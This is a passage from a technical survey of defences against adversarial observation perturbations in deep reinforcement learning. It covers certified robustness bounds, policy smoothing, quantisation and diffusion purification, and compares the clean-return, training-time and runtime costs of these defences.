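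CARRL, the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses such limits by taking the action with the highest $\underline{Q}$. At a budget of 0.12, the tiny network's ranges for the two actions overlap, but CARRL still goes right and guarantees a value of at least 1.14. However, *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) points out that this guarantee applies to the network's estimate, not the reward the agent receives. The maximin rule on a belief set has the same limitation. CARRL also suits only small observations, so *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested it on CartPole and a highway driving task but not on Atari games.

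This method certifies a return only if every action in the episode passes the check. The attacker then can't change any action, so the attacked return equals the clean one. If any action fails the check, the attacker may be able to change it and lead the agent to unchecked states. The tester then has to follow every action that the bounds leave possible, and two possible actions at each of 30 steps give about a billion sequences. Oikarinen and colleagues call the lowest return over all such sequences the absolute worst-case reward. It is a valid lower bound on the attacked return if the policy and the environment are deterministic.

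Because this search is so expensive, they also calculate a greedy worst-case reward, which follows only the possible action with the lowest estimated value at each step. This is an estimate and can be too high. In a small Freeway test, it matched the absolute version perfectly at three of five budgets, and in 37 of 40 episodes at the other two. The results for full games at a budget of 1/255 were:

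| Agent | Return under PGD | Greedy worst case | Actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| RADIAL-DQN, Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.4% |
| SA-DQN, Freeway | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| RADIAL-DQN, Freeway | 33.35 | 33.25 | 99.8% |
| SA-DQN, BankHeist | 1,237.0 | 1,196.5 | 97.6% |
| RADIAL-DQN, BankHeist | 1,349.5 | 1,344.5 | 98.1% |
| SA-DQN, RoadRunner | 44,300 | 0 | 60.2% |
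| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 44,445 | 45,770 | 99.4% |

For SA-DQN in Pong and Freeway, the certified return equals the return under attack, except for any difference of a step or so hidden by rounding. In RoadRunner, the agent scored 44,300 under PGD, but its certified return under the greedy worst case is zero. The absolute worst case can't be higher, so neither bound guarantees the agent any points. Either PGD missed an attack that would wipe out most of the score or the bounds are too loose, and we can't tell which from these figures.

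An undefended A3C agent in Pong had an even wider gap, scoring 21 under PGD and −21 in the greedy worst case. A certificate also does not cover larger perturbation budgets, such as the 5/255 at which SA-DQN collapsed in Pong.

### Adding noise to every observation

Policy smoothing is an input transformation with a proof. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation and acts on the result:

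$$\bar{\pi}(\cdot\,|\,o_t) = \pi(\cdot\,|\,o_t + \delta_t), \qquad \delta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The idea comes from randomised smoothing for image classifiers. An attacker who shifts an image by a fixed amount moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies without changing its shape. If the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the original and shifted clouds overlap so much that the classifier's most common answer must stay the same.

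This proof does not carry over to an episode, because the attacker acts repeatedly and sees the result of each step. Suppose the noise makes the corridor cart's first reading too high, so the cart steers too far left. The attacker sees this and can push the cart further left at the next step. If the noise had instead cancelled the first perturbation, the attacker could have saved the rest of its budget. The second perturbation therefore depends on the first draw of noise, and the noisy observations no longer form a shifted copy of the original cloud.

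Kumar and colleagues proved a version that allows for such an attacker. They limit the total size of the perturbations $\epsilon_t$ over the episode:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\epsilon_t\|_2^2} \le B$$

If the smoothed agent achieves some outcome with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks, then under any attack within this budget it still achieves that outcome with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

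where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The outcome can be anything that either happens or doesn't, such as winning a game or earning a return above 100. The proof has three steps:

1. An attacker gains nothing by choosing at random, because at least one of its possible choices does as much damage as the average.
2. Take the last two perturbations and hold everything before them fixed. The noise still to come is an ordinary Gaussian, so the worst-case probability depends on the combined size of the two perturbations and not on their directions. Merging them into the earlier step leaves it unchanged.
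3. Repeating this moves the whole budget into the first observation. The formula then follows from comparing two Gaussians whose centres are $B$ apart.

Kumar and colleagues also construct a one-step game in which an attacker achieves exactly this bound. Any tighter bound would therefore need extra assumptions about the game or the policy.

### A worked certificate

Suppose the corridor cart uses noise of $\sigma = 0.2$ and reaches the end of the corridor in 9,625 of 10,000 test episodes without an attack. The true success rate could be slightly lower than the measured 96.25%. Subtracting about 1.2 percentage points for sampling error, using Hoeffding's inequality, gives a lower bound of $p = 0.95$ with 95% confidence.

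For a total perturbation of $B = 0.2$, the certified success rate is

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.95) - 0.2/0.2\big) = \Phi(1.645 - 1) = \Phi(0.645) \approx 0.74$$

No attacker with a total perturbation budget of 0.2 can reduce the cart's success rate below 74%. The guaranteed minimum is 87% for a budget of 0.1 and 36% for a budget of 0.4.

When the return is a score, the same theorem applies to one threshold at a time. In CartPole, the agent earns 1 for each step it survives, so the expected return under attack is at least

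$$\sum_t \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_t) - B/\sigma\big)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of surviving to step $t$ without an attack. If $p_t$ is at least 0.95 throughout a 200-step episode, the bound at $B = \sigma$ is 148.

### A budget for each step and a budget for the episode

Most experiments described so far give the attacker a new budget at every step. If one budget covers the whole episode, the attacker can use all of it at the decisive moment, such as when the ball in Pong reaches the paddle, but then has none left for later steps.

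If an attacker can make a change of straight-line length $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, the total is at most

$$B = \varepsilon\sqrt{H}$$

For 500 steps, $\sqrt{H}$ is about 22.4, so the cart's certificate for a total of 0.2 covers 0.009 per step. A budget of 0.05 per step allows a total of 1.12, for which the certified success rate is about 0.004%. To bring the certified rate back to 74%, $\sigma$ would have to rise to 1.12 without lowering the cart's success rate, and few steering policies could work with that much noise.

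Converting a per-step certificate into one for an episode budget also weakens the guarantee. A certificate for 0.009 at every step covers an episode budget of only 0.009, because the attacker may use the whole budget in a single step.

The usual ε-ball limits each number separately, so its limit must be converted to a straight-line length. A change of 1/255 in every pixel of an 84-by-84 frame has a length of 84/255, or 0.33, and over 500 frames the total is 7.4. To give the 74% guarantee, smoothing would need noise of about that size on each pixel, where values run only from 0 to 1. The straight-line budget also permits different attacks. With a total of 1, an attacker could change every pixel of one frame by 3 brightness levels, or turn a single pixel from black to white. A small object such as Pong's ball covers only a few pixels, so a modest budget might be enough to erase it.

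### How close the smoothing certificates come to measured returns

Kumar and colleagues tested smoothed agents in CartPole and a version of Pong that ends after one point. The return they certified for these agents against any attacker was higher than the return undefended agents achieved under one particular attack. When attacked, the smoothed agents scored much higher than the certified return, possibly because the attack was weak. It averaged over 128 draws of noise, but the agent acts on a single draw, so a perturbation that works on average can fail on that draw.

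The certificate gave no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong. The theorem also covers games in which one early mistake ruins every later reward, whereas losing a point in Pong barely affects the next one. An attacker needs a larger total perturbation to spoil more points in Pong, but the formula does not account for this.

Wu and colleagues' CROP certifies both actions and returns. For actions, the agent averages its network's $Q$ over many noisy copies of the observation. With these averages rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ as the two highest, the action cannot change under any perturbation shorter than

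$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big)$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$, $q_1 = 0.7$ and $q_2 = 0.5$, the radius is 0.052, or 0.046 after allowing for the sampling error of 10,000 copies. In Pong, the radius was largest as the ball flew towards the agent's paddle, so the agent's actions were hardest to change when they mattered most. The radius fell sharply after the opponent missed.

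One version of CROP bounds percentiles of the return by sampling whole noisy episodes and applying the formula above with $B = \varepsilon\sqrt{H}$. If $\varepsilon\sqrt{H} = \sigma$, for example, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the noisy returns without an attack. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fixes the noise in advance and so does not cover an adaptive attacker. But Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives the same formula for adaptive attackers, so the percentile bound should still hold.

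The other version starts from one fixed state and follows every action that the certified radii leave possible. On Freeway, its certified returns often equalled the returns under PGD. However, the episodes were only 200 steps long and the returns were small. With a budget of 1.2 per step, the RADIAL agent's certified return was 2 at $\sigma = 0.75$ and 1 at $\sigma = 1.0$. In Pong, the method certified a non-zero return only for small budgets and little noise.

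The statistical confidence in these search results is also lower the more states the attacker can affect. Each state's check can fail with probability 5%, so the guaranteed confidence in the whole certificate is $0.95^N$ if the attacker can affect $N$ states, which is below one half by $N = 14$. Wu and colleagues expect $N$ to be small in practice, but their threat model allows an attack at every step. For 200 states, lowering the error rate to 0.025% per state would restore 95% confidence overall and widen the sampling margin only from 1.2% to 2.0% of the value range.

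### Certifying a risk-averse return

An average return can hide rare disasters. Li and colleagues extended smoothing certificates to a measure that penalises them:

$$U(R) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[R], \qquad \beta < 0$$

An agent that earns 10 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the other averages 9, but its risk-averse value at $\beta = -0.4$ is 5.4. An agent that always earns 8 has a risk-averse value of 8.

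To find a lower bound, Li and colleagues consider the probability distribution $p$ of whole episodes without an attack. They then search for the lowest $U$ over every distribution $q$ within a certain divergence of $p$:

$$\min_{q:\; D(q\|p) \le \varepsilon'} \;\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

This set includes distributions that no attacker could produce, so the bound may be too low, but the search reduces to a convex problem with two unknowns. If the budget $\varepsilon$ limits the sum of all absolute changes, the divergence is the total variation distance and the threshold is $\varepsilon' = 2\Phi(\varepsilon/2\sigma) - 1$, which is 0.38 when $\varepsilon = \sigma = 0.2$. For the cart's 95% success rate, that threshold alone guarantees only 57%, while Kumar and colleagues' formula guarantees 74%. A finer divergence, which they use for budgets that limit straight-line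 distance, avoids this loss.

The derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation, on the grounds that an early perturbation affects everything after it. This argument is not a proof, since an attacker might do better by waiting. The policy smoothing theorem removes the need for the assumption, because it limits how much any adaptive attack can change the probability of any outcome, and both divergences depend only on these probabilities.

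A possible error in the finer threshold matters more. The published formula contains the term $\log\theta/(2\varepsilon)$, where $\theta$ is a parameter of the divergence, but the correct term is $\sigma\log\theta/\varepsilon$. The two agree only at $\sigma = 0.5$. At $\theta = 2$ and $\varepsilon = \sigma = 0.2$, the published threshold is 0.08 instead of 0.19, so it leaves out some distributions that an attacker can produce. If the experiments used the published formula, the straight-line certificates for Lunar Lander ($\sigma = 0.05$) and CartPole ($\sigma = 0.2$) may be too high. The third task, machine replacement, used $\sigma = 0.5$ and is unaffected.

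On all three tasks, risk-averse training generally raised the certified bounds, especially at large budgets. One possible reason comes from the machine replacement task, where repair costs 2 for a worn machine and 5 for a broken one. A risk-averse agent repairs earlier, so a slight misjudgment of wear is less likely to change its decision. Too much risk aversion lowered the bounds again. In Lunar Lander, they rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. Li and colleagues report no returns under attack, so it is unknown how close the certified bounds are to measured performance.

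### What quantisation and purification can guarantee

If a reading is further than $\varepsilon$ from the nearest bin boundary, the attacker cannot change the binned value that the policy receives. If this holds for every reading, the action is certified without any analysis of the network. When some readings are closer to a boundary, a tester can run the policy on every combination of binned values the attacker could cause. CartPole has four readings, so with bins at least $2\varepsilon$ wide there are at most 16 combinations. If they all lead to the same action, that action is certified. This check is exact, whereas interval bounds can be loose.

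In the rounding experiments by Luu, Kang and colleagues, however, the bins were too narrow for the basic guarantee to cover anything. The guarantee is more promising for Atari games. If no shade in a game's processed frames lies within the attack budget of a bin boundary, the attacked return provably equals the clean return.

A learned denoiser has no comparable guarantee, because nothing limits its error on an observation chosen to mislead it. But the policy smoothing guarantee holds regardless of how the observation is processed after the noise is added, so the "policy" in the theorem can include a denoiser, a quantiser or a memory of past observations. Suppose the cart succeeds in only 60% of episodes with noise of 0.2, and a denoiser raises this to 95%. At $B = 0.2$, the certified rate rises from 23% to 74%. The noise has to be added before any other processing. If a quantiser came first,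 a perturbation of 0.05 could push an observation across a boundary and change the quantiser's output by 0.2, and the certificate would no longer cover it.

### Why smoothing usually needs robust training

The strength of the certificate depends on how well the agent performs with noisy observations, so Kumar and colleagues add noise during training as well as afterwards. In practice, policy smoothing therefore combines an input transformation with a form of robust training. Ahmed adds noise only during training, so the deployed path-finding agents have no certificate.

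In Wu and colleagues' Freeway experiments, clean scores and certified radii depended strongly on how the agent was trained. As $\sigma$ increased, the clean scores of agents with standard training fell quickly and their certified radii stayed small. Training with noise of only 0.005 did not prevent this. SA-DQN and RADIAL agents kept their clean scores even at $\sigma = 4.0$, and SA-DQN's certified radius exceeded 2.0.

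Noise of 4.0 on pixels between 0 and 1 hides almost everything in a single frame. Averaging over 10,000 copies may recover some of the image, but the agents may also rely very little on their observations. A Freeway agent that always moves forward has an unlimited certified radius because no observation can change its action.

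## What each defence costs

A Freeway agent that always moves forward is immune to false observations, but it scores about 21 where a good agent scores 34. Most defences lower the score much less. They can also lengthen training, slow every decision, or require data and access that the defender may not have.

In the table, percentages compare each agent with an undefended one from the same study. The undefended Freeway agent scores about 34.

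| Defence | Clean return | Training | Running | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | Ant −3%, Walker2d −6%, Hopper +5%, Freeway 30 | 48% longer per iteration | One forward pass | ε, retraining |
| PA-ATLA | Ant −20%, Walker2d −33%, Hopper −1% | About twice WocaR's steps | One forward pass | ε, retraining, a simulator |
| WocaR | Freeway 31.2 | 3.0–8.3 hours per million frames | One forward pass | ε, retraining |
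| CAR-DQN | Freeway 33.3–34.0 | 3.1 hours per million frames | One forward pass | ε, retraining |
| Rounding | Ant −5%, Walker2d and Hopper about the same | 2% longer | Under 1% longer | Retraining, a bin width for each task |
| Codebook for each reading | Freeway 33.5 | 5% longer per iteration | One short lookup per reading | Retraining, a codebook size for each task |
| K-means | Ant −30%, Walker2d −13%, Hopper −6% | Twice as long | 20% longer | Retraining, a codebook size for each task |
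| Autoencoder | Ant −12.5%, Walker2d about the same, Hopper −8% | 15–20 minutes after the policy is finished | 2% longer | ε, stored clean states, the policy and Q-networks |
| DP-DQN, ordinary diffusion | Freeway 28.8 | 31.5 hours on top of a finished DQN | 6.6 frames per second (SA-DQN: 502) | 30 clean episodes, retraining |
| DP-DQN, distilled diffusion | Freeway 31.2 | 25 hours on top of a finished DQN | 93 frames per second | 30 clean episodes, retraining |
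| Maximin with an exact belief set | CartPole unchanged | None in CartPole | 2.3–34 times as long | ε, equations of motion, Q-values |

### Clean return

Of the transformations that Luu, Kang and colleagues tested, k-means lowers the return most when there is no attack. The return falls from 6,859 to 4,785 on Ant, from 6,242 to 5,455 on Walker2d and from 3,476 to 3,253 on Hopper. The Ant loss is far larger than the spread between runs, but the Hopper loss is not. SAC-SA, the agent with the smoothness penalty, scores 6,626 on Ant, 5,895 on Walker2d and 3,652 on Hopper. PA-ATLA's losses in the table are less certain because it uses a different learning algorithm from the SAC baseline.

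Whether a clean loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. If a defence loses $C$ in a clean episode and gains $G$ in an attacked one, it raises the average return only if the share of attacked episodes is above

$$p = \frac{C}{C+G}$$

On Ant, K-means lowers return by 2,074 in clean episodes and raises it by 5,065 under the most damaging attack, so it improves average return only if more than 29% of episodes are attacked. For SAC-SA, which loses only 233 in clean episodes but also gains much less under attack, the threshold is about 11%. If a single fall would wreck the robot, the average is the wrong measure, and even rare attacks can justify a large loss in clean episodes.

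The Freeway scores make the losses look smaller than they are, because only about 13 of the 34 points depend on seeing the cars. SA-DQN loses 4 of those 13 points, and the two versions of DP-DQN lose 2.8 and 5.2.

The loss also depends on how a method searches for the worst observation. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, which introduced CAR-DQN, reports clean Freeway scores for SA-DQN of 30.0 with convex relaxation and 33.6 with a gradient search. But the gradient version drops to 21.1 under attack, roughly what the always-forward agent earns. CAR-DQN with a gradient search has a clean score of 34.0. In RoadRunner, it raises the standard agent's clean return from 41,492 to 49,700, although some of this gain may come from training that agent for another 4.5 million steps.

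Losses can be much larger in tasks with safety limits. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports a clean return of 553 for a hardened agent in a simulated drone task, compared with 1,137 for an undefended one. In a driving task, agents trained with a different safe-learning algorithm had no safety violations at budgets up to 0.10, but they drove more slowly and their return was 7% to 15% lower.

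### Training time

Luu, Nguyen and colleagues timed training on Walker2d. A plain SAC agent took 0.0220 seconds per iteration. Adding a codebook raised this to 0.0232, and adding the smoothness penalty instead raised it to 0.0326. Over a million iterations, these come to 6.1, 6.4 and 9.1 hours. The penalty adds more time because every update includes a search for the worst nearby observation, while the codebook only requires looking up values and adjusting them.

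K-means is slower than rounding because it searches a far larger codebook. On Ant, a million training steps took 5.28 hours without either, 5.38 with rounding and 10.54 with k-means. K-means therefore took about twice as long as rounding on Ant, which has 111 readings per observation, and it took about 2.5 times as long on Hopper, which has 11. These timings, reported by Luu, Kang and colleagues, don't support their claim that the gap widens as observations gain dimensions.

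In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, WocaR needed half as many steps as the alternating methods ATLA and PA-ATLA on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and three-quarters as many on Ant. Neither alternating method has a DQN version, and Sun, Liu and colleagues consider this kind of training too demanding for agents that observe images.

Three studies timed robust DQN training on Atari games. SA-DQN took between 5.8 and 6.3 hours per million frames in all three, and RADIAL took 2.7 or 2.8 in the two that included it. WocaR's time varied much more, from 3.0 hours in its developers' tests to 4.4 and 8.3 in the others. The hardware differed, but the similar SA-DQN times suggest the WocaR implementations differed too. A defender should therefore time the code they plan to use instead of relying on a published ranking.

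To train DP-DQN, Sun and Zheng spent 1.5 hours on the ordinary diffusion model, 18 on a standard DQN for Pong and 30 on pessimistic training. The pessimistic training covered only a million frames, so each frame took almost five times as long as in their SA-DQN runs. It may not have been worth the time in Pong, where putting the diffusion model in front of the standard DQN gave nearly the same score under attack. A defender who already had a DQN could have got most of the protection by training only the diffusion model, which took 1.5 hours.

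### Time per decision

A robustly trained policy runs as fast as an undefended one of the same size. Sun and Zheng measured 502 frames per second for SA-DQN and 635 for WocaR, although both use the same network structure. Differences of this size in their timings are therefore weak evidence that one defence runs faster than another.

Luu, Kang and colleagues timed the transformations over 50 episodes of Ant, including the simulation. The episodes took 91 seconds with no defence, 91.5 with rounding, 92.5 with the autoencoders and 109.5 with K-means. If every episode lasts the usual 1,000 steps, K-means adds about 0.4 milliseconds to each decision. The agent has to act every 50 milliseconds in Ant and every 8 in Hopper and Walker2d, so all of these transformations are fast enough.

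But these timings come from a Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU. Ant's codebook has 500,000 centroids of 111 numbers each and takes up about 220 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Comparing an observation with every centroid requires more than 500 times as much arithmetic as running a policy network with two layers of 256 neurons. A small processor on a robot might not finish this search in time without a faster method. A separate 16-value codebook for each of Ant's 111 readings would require storing only 1,776 numbers.

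DP-DQN with ordinary diffusion is too slow to play Atari games in real time, even on the RTX 3090 GPU that Sun and Zheng used. The games run at 60 frames per second and agents usually act on every fourth frame, which leaves 67 milliseconds per decision. Ordinary diffusion runs at 6.6 frames per second, or about 150 milliseconds per decision. The distilled version takes about 11 milliseconds, well within the limit.

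Venkatesh and colleagues found that the maximin rule and its belief update together raised the time per action from 0.0080 to 0.0548 milliseconds on the small grid, from 0.035 to 0.081 on the continuous grid and from 0.034 to 1.14 in CartPole. The CartPole time is 34 times the greedy agent's, but the simulation allows 20 milliseconds per action, so the delay does no harm there.

The number of points the agent must check doubles with each added reading. In CartPole, it checks two values for each of four readings, which gives $2^4 = 16$ points. Hopper has eleven readings and would need 2,048 points. If the time grew in proportion, each decision would take about 146 milliseconds, 18 times what Hopper allows. BP-DQN avoids this growth by using 30 particles regardless of the number of readings, and it runs at 192 frames per second on its maze, but its learned belief may exclude the true state.

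### Data, access and tuning

The robust training methods in the table need an estimate of ε before training, and the maximin rule needs one to build its belief set. A diffusion model trained on clean frames doesn't need one, although the best number of denoising steps may still depend on ε.

Clean data is usually easier to get. Sun and Zheng trained their diffusion models on 30 clean episodes, and Luu, Kang and colleagues trained their autoencoders on states that their agents had stored during training. Training the autoencoders also requires the policy and its Q-network, which the Min Q attack uses to produce training examples. Training against a live attacker needs a simulator in practice, since a real robot arm could break objects while it learns.

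Tuning can take longer than the final training run. Luu, Kang and colleagues tried three codebook sizes for K-means on Ant. At 10.54 hours per million steps and three million steps per run, one run at each size takes roughly 95 hours in total, compared with 16 for a single undefended agent. They also tried five budgets for the autoencoder. Each takes only 15 to 20 minutes because the policy stays the same, so all five take less than two hours.

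When the task changes, robustly trained policies and policies trained on quantised inputs both need retraining. A separate denoiser might still work if the robot and its sensors are the same and the new task leads to similar states. If a walking robot now has to climb stairs, the denoiser also needs new data, because otherwise it may distort accurate but unfamiliar observations to resemble those it was trained on.

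### Which defences fit a finished policy

A defender can place an autoencoder or diffusion purifier in front of a trained policy. The maximin rule can also work with trained Q-values, as it did in CartPole without retraining. Wide bins, learned codebooks and K-means should be present during training, so they suit only a policy that the defender can still retrain.

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested seven input transformations, including 4-bit quantisation, added noise and clipping of unusual values, on policies that had already been trained. The tests used DQN, PPO and SAC agents in a lunar landing game and a motorway driving simulation. Some of the defences did more harm than the attacks. A likely reason is that the policies had never learned to act on transformed inputs.

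Averaging the last three observations consistently did well. It reduces independent noise by about 42% and requires no training, but it delays the agent's view of steady movement by one step. If the corridor cart moves 0.03 per step, its averaged position is wrong by 0.03 even without an attacker. Averaging also doesn't weaken an attack that adds 0.05 to every reading. The RoAd-RL software computes its attacks on the policy without the defence, so the good results may not hold against an attacker who knows about the averaging.

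### A fast robot controller

Suppose a two-legged robot has to act every 8 milliseconds, and its designers have a good simulator and can retrain the policy. Diffusion is too slow at the speeds above. The maximin rule is also a poor fit, because it compares a finite list of actions and the robot's motors take continuous commands.

Rounding is the least demanding option to try first. It added only 2% to training time on Ant. On Walker2d it did not reduce clean return, and it more than doubled the lowest attacked return, even when the attacker knew about the rounding. If that isn't enough, the designers could combine the smoothness penalty with a small codebook for each reading. At 0.0350 seconds per iteration, three million training iterations would take 29 hours instead of 18. The finished controller would need only a few short lookups and one forward pass.

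The designers should then train a new attacker against the finished controller, because the smoothness penalty can fail against attacks that plan ahead. If the penalty fails, K-means is worth trying, provided the robot's processor can search the codebook in time. For a robot like Ant, K-means has a higher average return than SAC-SA only if more than about 37% of episodes include an attacker. The designers might still choose K-means even if attacks are rarer, if repairing a fallen robot costs far more than walking slowly.

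### A slow planner with a fixed policy

Suppose a warehouse operator buys a program that assigns routes to delivery carts every 10 seconds. The operator can run the program's network but not retrain it, which rules out robust training and any quantiser that the policy must be trained with. An autoencoder trained on Min Q attacks is also impractical unless the supplier gives access to the networks' gradients.

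Even if purification takes 150 milliseconds, it uses only 1.5% of the interval. If the planner works from camera images, the operator can train a diffusion model on recordings from normal days. The program also has time to draw several reconstructions and run the planner on each. If the routes differ, it can hold the carts or ask a person, which avoids acting on a single plausible but wrong image.

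If the inputs are cart positions instead, a false position often looks as normal as a true one, and the planner's history matters more. An operator who knows the equations of motion, has a trusted limit on the sensor error and can access the planner's Q-values could use a belief set and the maximin rule. At CartPole's speed, checking every combination of two values for each of 12 readings would take about 0.3 seconds. With 20 readings it would take about 75 seconds, so the operator would have to check only a sample of the possible states and lose the guarantee of including the true worst case.

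The operator can test either defence on old recordings before using it with any carts. The planner's network stays the same, so the defence can reduce clean return only where it changes the chosen route. The operator can count those changes and check whether the new routes are slower.
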